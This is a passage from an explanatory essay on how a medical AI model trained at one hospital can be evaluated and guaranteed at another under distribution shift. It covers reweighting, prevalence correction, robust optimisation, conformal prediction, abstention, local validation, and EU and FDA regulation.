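| Non-uniform robustness with regular open sets | Some margin at every input and no hairline gaps | Moore-closure | Almost every neural network still qualifies |
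| Probabilistic robustness | The behaviour in more than a share τ of similar cases | Factivity, and Countermodels in Hornischer's example | Attacks remain possible, and the result depends on τ and on the noise |
| Global robustness with abstention | No conflicting labels on similar inputs | Robustness, and either Countermodels or Moore-closure | Some patients get no answer |

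## What can be guaranteed at a new hospital, and on what assumptions

Hospital B can get a guarantee in two ways. It can assume something about how its patients relate to Hospital A's and calculate a guarantee from that assumption, or it can label some of its own cases and test the model on them. The first way takes less work, and statisticians have developed several versions of it. The mathematics is sound in each version, so Hospital B can rely on the guarantee only if it has good reason to believe the assumption.

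### Reweighting Hospital A's cases

Under covariate shift, Hospital A's test results contain the information Hospital B needs, but in the wrong proportions. Let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the frequencies of input x at the two hospitals. To correct the proportions, Hospital B gives each of Hospital A's test cases a weight:

w(x) = p_B(x) / p_A(x)

The model's average error on the weighted cases is then an estimate of its error at Hospital B.

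Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of patients under 65 and 25% of older patients. At Hospital A, 80% of patients are under 65, so the overall error is 9%. At Hospital B, only 30% are under 65. To estimate the error at Hospital B without any labels from it, we weight each younger patient from Hospital A by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each older patient by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, which gives 19%.

The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on older patients at both hospitals. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of patient at Hospital B also occurs at Hospital A. If Hospital B treats children and Hospital A doesn't, calculating the statistical weight for a child requires dividing by zero.

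Overlap becomes less plausible as the inputs become more detailed. Researchers often estimate the weights by training a second model to tell the two hospitals' cases apart, since the model's odds that a case comes from Hospital B are proportional to w(x). This can work when the inputs are age and sex. But Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from a whole X-ray almost every time, so nearly all of Hospital A's images would get a weight close to zero, and the estimate would depend on the few others.

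Even moderate weights make the estimate less precise. In the age example, 1,000 weighted test cases from Hospital A give only about as much precision as 390 unweighted ones, by the usual approximation, because 200 older patients supply most of the estimate. Developers can also reweight cases during training, with similar problems. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this reweighting as potentially unstable in finite samples. In simulations for *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), a study of students' outcomes, reweighting reduced errors when the shift was large but added noise and made predictions worse when the shift was small.

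Hospital records create a further difficulty because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they decide to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for covariate shift together. If doctors at Hospital A test a quarter of the patients of some kind, each tested patient counts four times, and the weight w(x) then applies as before. Their method needs four assumptions:

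- The decision to test depends only on features in the record.
- The shift between the hospitals is a covariate shift.
- Every kind of patient at the first hospital has some chance of being tested.
- The hospitals overlap, with a limit on how large the weights can get.

Nobody can test the first two directly from the available data.

Ulichney and Coston tried the method on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. They first simulated outcomes for these real patients so that they would know the true error. Their estimates had the least bias of the four methods they compared. They also used real laboratory results as outcomes, but couldn't check those estimates because doctors hadn't ordered the tests for everyone. For a blood marker of heart problems, the uncorrected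 error from the first hospital was well below their estimate at two of the three others.

In a separate set of simulations, the relation between inputs and outcomes differed between the two settings, which is called concept shift. Every method became more biased as the difference grew. Hospital B would have no labels, so it would have no way to notice this.

### Correcting for prevalence

The earlier pneumonia example showed how Hospital B can work out its own prevalence, 2%, from the share of patients the model flags. It can then correct the model's probabilities by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the ratio of the two hospitals' prevalence odds:

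(0.02/0.98) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.082

A positive result at Hospital A has odds of 180 to 80, or 2.25. Multiplying by 0.082 gives odds of 0.18, so about 16% of positive results at Hospital B are correct. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains that the correction requires the frequency of each label in the training data but no labels from the new setting, so the vendor would need to disclose those frequencies. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image classification tasks, recommends also revisiting the decision threshold and the performance measure, because both can mislead after prevalence changes.

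All of this assumes that each disease looks the same at both hospitals. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. They built classifiers for slides of breast tissue on four large networks pretrained on pathology images, and set a triage threshold using slides from a public dataset. On 118 slides from another hospital, specificity fell from 48–53% to 0–7%, so the classifiers cleared almost none of the slides they should have cleared.

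A pure prevalence shift leaves specificity unchanged, so it can't explain this drop in specificity. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how the hospitals acquired the images, which made the scores of benign slides closer to those of lesions. The classifiers still ranked slides fairly well, with an AUC across three broad classes of 0.82–0.86 at the hospital, compared with 0.86–0.88 on the public data. A new threshold set on local slides might therefore recover much of the lost specificity, but a prevalence correction would be the wrong remedy.

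The correction also can't add a diagnosis that the new hospital's records leave out. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined a case where the new site's labelling standard could not represent one of the classes. The methods it tested for estimating class frequencies did not reveal this, so someone had to find it out from the site's documentation.

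### Preparing for the worst case

Instead of assuming one kind of shift, developers can list the distributions they want to be ready for and choose the model whose worst error across the list is lowest. This is distributionally robust optimisation. In symbols, for a set U of distributions, it solves:

minimise over f: the maximum over Q in U of the error of f on Q

The set U serves as the domain in Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness. Suppose U contains three hospitals and developers have two candidate models.

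| | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 | Error at hospital 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 10% | 12% | 10.7% | 12% |

Training on the average favours Model 1, while robust optimisation favours Model 2, which makes twice as many errors at the first two hospitals. The guarantee for Model 2 also covers any new hospital whose cases are a mixture of those at the first three. Its error there is a weighted average of 10%, 10% and 12%, so it can't exceed 12%. The guarantee doesn't apply to a hospital with a new type of scanner, because its cases aren't a mixture of those at the first three.

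Prevalence shift is an easy case because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can never fall below the lower of the two. A model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is at least 80% accurate under any prevalence shift.

Developers can also define U by distance, for example as every distribution that gives every set of labelled cases a probability within five percentage points of its probability at Hospital A. A classifier's error can then rise by at most five points. But checking that Hospital B is within this distance requires labels from Hospital B. Enlarging U doesn't solve the problem, because if U contains both B₁ and B₂, the two versions of Hospital B with opposite labels, every classifier has a worst-case error of at least 50%. The impossibility argument is in effect the case where U contains every distribution.

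### Prediction sets with a promised success rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, which might contain "pneumonia", "healthy", both or neither. The set is meant to include the correct label for at least, say, 90% of patients.

The method needs some labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on. Each gets a score, which is high if the model gave the correct label a low probability. With 99 such cases, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. For a new patient, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the 99 cases, the score of the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds even for a poor model, but its sets will often include both labels.

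A distribution shift breaks the step about the ranking. Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues repaired it in 2019 by giving each of the 99 cases the weight w(x) from above. The new patient also gets a weight. If that weight is so large that the labelled cases make up less than 90% of the total, the algorithm in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) returns an infinite threshold, and the set includes every label. When the 99 cases have an average weight of 1, this happens for any patient whose weight is above 11, which means that such patients are more than 11 times as common at Hospital B as at Hospital A. An uninformative answer is probably the right one for them.

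In simulations in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025), the weighted method stayed close to its 90% coverage target while the ordinary method fell short. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that the theorem requires the same overlap as reweighting. The theorem holds when the weights are known, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025). A hospital would have to estimate them.

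The 90% is also an average over all the labelled samples the hospital might have drawn. Hospital B has only one sample, and coverage with that sample may be below 90%. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that aiming for somewhat more than 90% can give a guarantee that holds for most samples.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026) reported the largest of these tests across hospitals in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. They predicted deaths among 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 American hospitals, and used different hospitals for training, setting the threshold and testing. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, because hospitals differ in what they measure. They didn't use the full weighting method.

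With one of their models, the sets included the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, just under the 90% target, but for only 16.1% of those who died. This can happen because fewer than 11% of the patients died, so a method can come close to 90% by predicting survival for nearly everyone. When You and colleagues set thresholds by outcome and predicted risk together, the share rose to 90.8% among patients who died, but the sets then contained both "dies" and "survives" for 63.7% of patients.

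Averages across hospitals were misleading too. When the researchers pooled the test hospitals, separate thresholds brought both groups of patients closer to the target. Within individual hospitals, the improvement was smaller for all three models and became a slight loss for one, though chance could explain that loss. Pooled results looked better partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the sets include the true outcome for 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target even though the first hospital falls short of it.

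### Declining to answer

Selective prediction lets a model answer only the cases it can handle. The abstaining classifiers in the previous section guaranteed that small changes to an image wouldn't swap one diagnosis for another, but the diagnosis could still be wrong. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) describe a method that guarantees correct answers, even if how often each input occurs changes in any way.

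In the earlier example of a cut-off on lung density, every cut-off from 300 to 700 fits Hospital A's data. The method answers only where all these cut-offs agree, as they do for a patient who scores 250 or 800. If the true cut-off is one of them, every answer is correct. At the hospital where the scanner gives everyone a score near 500, the cut-offs disagree, so the method never answers, which is better than guessing.

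The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct at both hospitals. Suppose Hospital B's scanner adds 500 to every score. A healthy patient who would have scored 250 at Hospital A now scores 750, and the method reports pneumonia with a guarantee. Balcan and colleagues state this assumption, but Hospital B's unlabelled scans would not show that it had failed.

Simpler methods abstain when an X-ray looks unfamiliar or when the model is unsure. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that unfamiliarity is a useful signal if there is a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a limit on what tests at the original site can establish. Suppose two models are identical except that one also responds to metal tokens, which Hospital A never uses. As with underspecification,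 the models have the same test scores, confidence and conformal coverage at Hospital A, but one of them fails at a hospital that uses tokens.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding the fault in advance requires looking inside the model, for example at its weights. Their theorem concerns what people can learn before the shift, and they acknowledge that it does not cover methods that observe the new setting. They also report a 28% reduction in errors with a monitor that abstained when unlabelled inputs had drifted. Any such figure should appear with the share of cases left unanswered, since a model can lower its error just by answering fewer questions.

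### Testing the model on local patients

The impossibility arguments don't apply to local validation, because they assume there are no labels from the new setting and local validation provides them. Ten randomly chosen, labelled X-rays would almost always be enough to tell whether B₁ or B₂ is real, since a classifier that is usually right in one is usually wrong in the other. A classifier with a 10% error rate has less than a 0.2% chance of getting five or more of the ten wrong.

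Estimating accuracy takes more cases. Suppose Hospital B labels 300 randomly chosen X-rays and the model is right about 90% of them. The usual 95% interval is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 3.4 percentage points either way

This formula relies on an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which the first section applied to Hospital A's test, holds for any true accuracy and any sample size. It guarantees a margin of five points with 95% confidence when N ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738 cases. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The number doesn't depend on the model's complexity or on how Hospital B differs from Hospital A. The cases only have to be correctly labeled and an independent random sample of those the model will be used on.

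But accuracy is often the wrong thing to measure. At a prevalence of 2%, a sample of 300 patients contains about six with pneumonia. If the model catches five of the six, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Labelling 300 flagged patients instead would show what share of the positive results is correct, to within about four points, but not how many patients the model missed. Hospital B needs to sample both flagged and unflagged patients, and the unflagged sample should be large because only about two in every 900 unflagged patients have pneumonia.

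If Hospital B uses its 300 cases to choose a new threshold, it also needs other cases to test the model at that threshold, for the same reason that developers keep a test set aside.

### What a local test leaves open

An overall score can hide poor performance in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 35 percentage points for the model's accuracy on that group. Labelling more patients from the group would help, but only if someone has thought of the group in advance.

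The labels may also arrive late or be wrong. A test of predicted one-year survival describes patients from at least a year ago. If doctors order a confirming scan mainly for patients the model flags, the patients it misses may never get a diagnosis, and the model's sensitivity will look better than it is. Radiologists who see the model's output before giving their own reading may also agree with it too readily. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but fixes none of these problems, because the interval accounts only for random sampling error.

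A local test is evidence about the distribution it sampled, but the hospital will change. Replacing a single scanner can be enough to change that distribution, as in the earlier example of a hospital with ten scanners. Monitoring the inputs can reveal a new scanner, but only new labels can reveal a strict concept shift.

### Whether broad generalisability is the wrong goal

If only local data can show how well a model performs at a hospital, it isn't obvious that developers should aim for models that work everywhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that the field puts too much emphasis on this aim. Journals ask for results from other hospitals because their readers come from many places, and vendors prefer products they can sell to everybody. They think this often produces a system that performs poorly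 or only moderately well at many sites when it could have done well at one.

Futoma and colleagues imagine a large hospital that builds a model to predict a contagious gut infection. A prospective study there finds that the model helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner hospital then adopts it, but it performs badly because it had implicitly relied on the first hospital's antibiotic control policy, which the second hospital lacks. Futoma and colleagues ask whether the first hospital should therefore stop using the model, and answer "Of course not". The first hospital needs to know that the model works on its own future patients and that it must update the model if the antibiotic policy ends.

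This argument is partly convincing. A model can reasonably use a local policy, and removing that information for the sake of other hospitals would make predictions worse for the hospital's own patients. It is harder to say how such a policy differs from a shortcut like the metal token, which also predicts disease at one hospital. Futoma and colleagues would ask whether the model is right for the right reasons, and whether it relies on variables that other centres collect differently. Answering those questions requires some understanding of how the model works, even at a single site.

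They also accept that broad generalisability may be feasible in some imaging tasks, such as detecting diabetic retinopathy, and that it is desirable in research on the causes of a disease, where local habits are just a nuisance. Training on data from many hospitals can also help. Among Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models, the one trained on two hospitals had the highest score at the third.

This position leads to recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. Futoma and colleagues call for close monitoring of all such systems, since patients and practices inevitably shift. But the hospitals with the most reason to doubt a bought-in model are often the least able to test it. Suppose a small hospital takes 1,500 chest X-rays a year and has a pneumonia prevalence of 2%. Collecting 738 random cases would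 take six months. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within ten points would take around 35 pneumonia patients, more than the hospital sees in a year, so the estimate may be out of date by the time it is ready. Someone must also read each X-ray carefully enough to label it reliably, and a small hospital may have no radiologist to spare and no statistician.

A broadly tested model appeals to a rural hospital that can't do its own testing. Futoma and colleagues suggest that methods might transfer better than models, but copying a method and training a model on its own data would make the hospital's shortage of data a bigger problem. They also suggest that a model might work at a neighbouring hospital with very similar practices. This seems more promising, since several small hospitals with the same scanners and similar patients could pool their labelled cases. They would still be assuming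 that they are similar, but that assumption is modest and partly checkable. Even a few dozen local cases would expose a gross failure like the loss of specificity that Hernandez and colleagues found.

### Testing AI like drugs

Small hospitals rely on drug trials run elsewhere, even for drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and the philosopher Alex John London has argued that medicine could treat AI in the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* describes such a trial of AI, in which researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women in breast screening either to two human readers or to one human reader with an AI system. In the initial results, the two groups had similar cancer detection rates, and the AI group needed considerably less work from staff.

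Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison with drugs is useful, and that AI developers should produce the same kind of information that drug testing does. A drug is only therapeutic at the right dose, for the right patients, alongside suitable other treatments. Testing gradually reveals these conditions and how far a doctor can depart from them. Jonathan Kimmelman and London call the whole package an intervention ensemble. Ratti and Zuchowski think people often wrongly conclude from the comparison that randomised trials will do for AI whatever they did for drugs.

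The equivalent for AI would be a learning ensemble with three parts:

- **Boundaries:** who can use the system, on what hardware and software, and with what input data.
- **Performance:** which measures the developers used and why, including how they traded missed cases against false alarms.
- **Function:** what the system is for, such as informing a doctor's decision or making it.

A well-built ensemble gives people reason to think that the system works under the stated conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski call this ensemble-reliability. Their term for whether the system will work somewhere new is use-reliability. A hospital judges this by comparing its own circumstances with the stated conditions. If its circumstances fall within the boundaries of those conditions, they say, the hospital can safely infer that the system will be reliable.

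That inference needs a complete list of the conditions that matter. Zech and colleagues discovered Mount Sinai's colour-inverted X-rays only by looking through the images by hand, and a developer can't list a boundary they haven't noticed. Drug testing has the same weakness in principle, but a tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a model's input depends on local machines, software and habits. Hospital B could still use the documentation to decide which differences to look for first and to design a short local test more easily.

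### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act counts AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval from an independent assessor. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 10 is the most relevant to Hospital B's problem because it requires training and testing data to take account of the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system.

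Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system according to its instructions and, if they control the input data, to make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

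American law has concentrated on changes to a model. Retraining on local data may be the best response to a shift, but Futoma and colleagues noted in 2020 that self-updating systems posed enormous regulatory challenges. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance and can then make them without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends that the plan explain how each change will be tested and assess the risks of each change. A manufacturer can therefore adapt a model to new hospitals within limits the FDA has examined, although it still needs labelled data to test the adapted version.

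Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports are a poor way to detect distribution shift, because a doctor who misses the same case of pneumonia as the model may never learn that the model was wrong. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules on planned changes require a manufacturer to test its model at each hospital that buys it, so a model can comply with both before anyone has tried it on Hospital B's patients.
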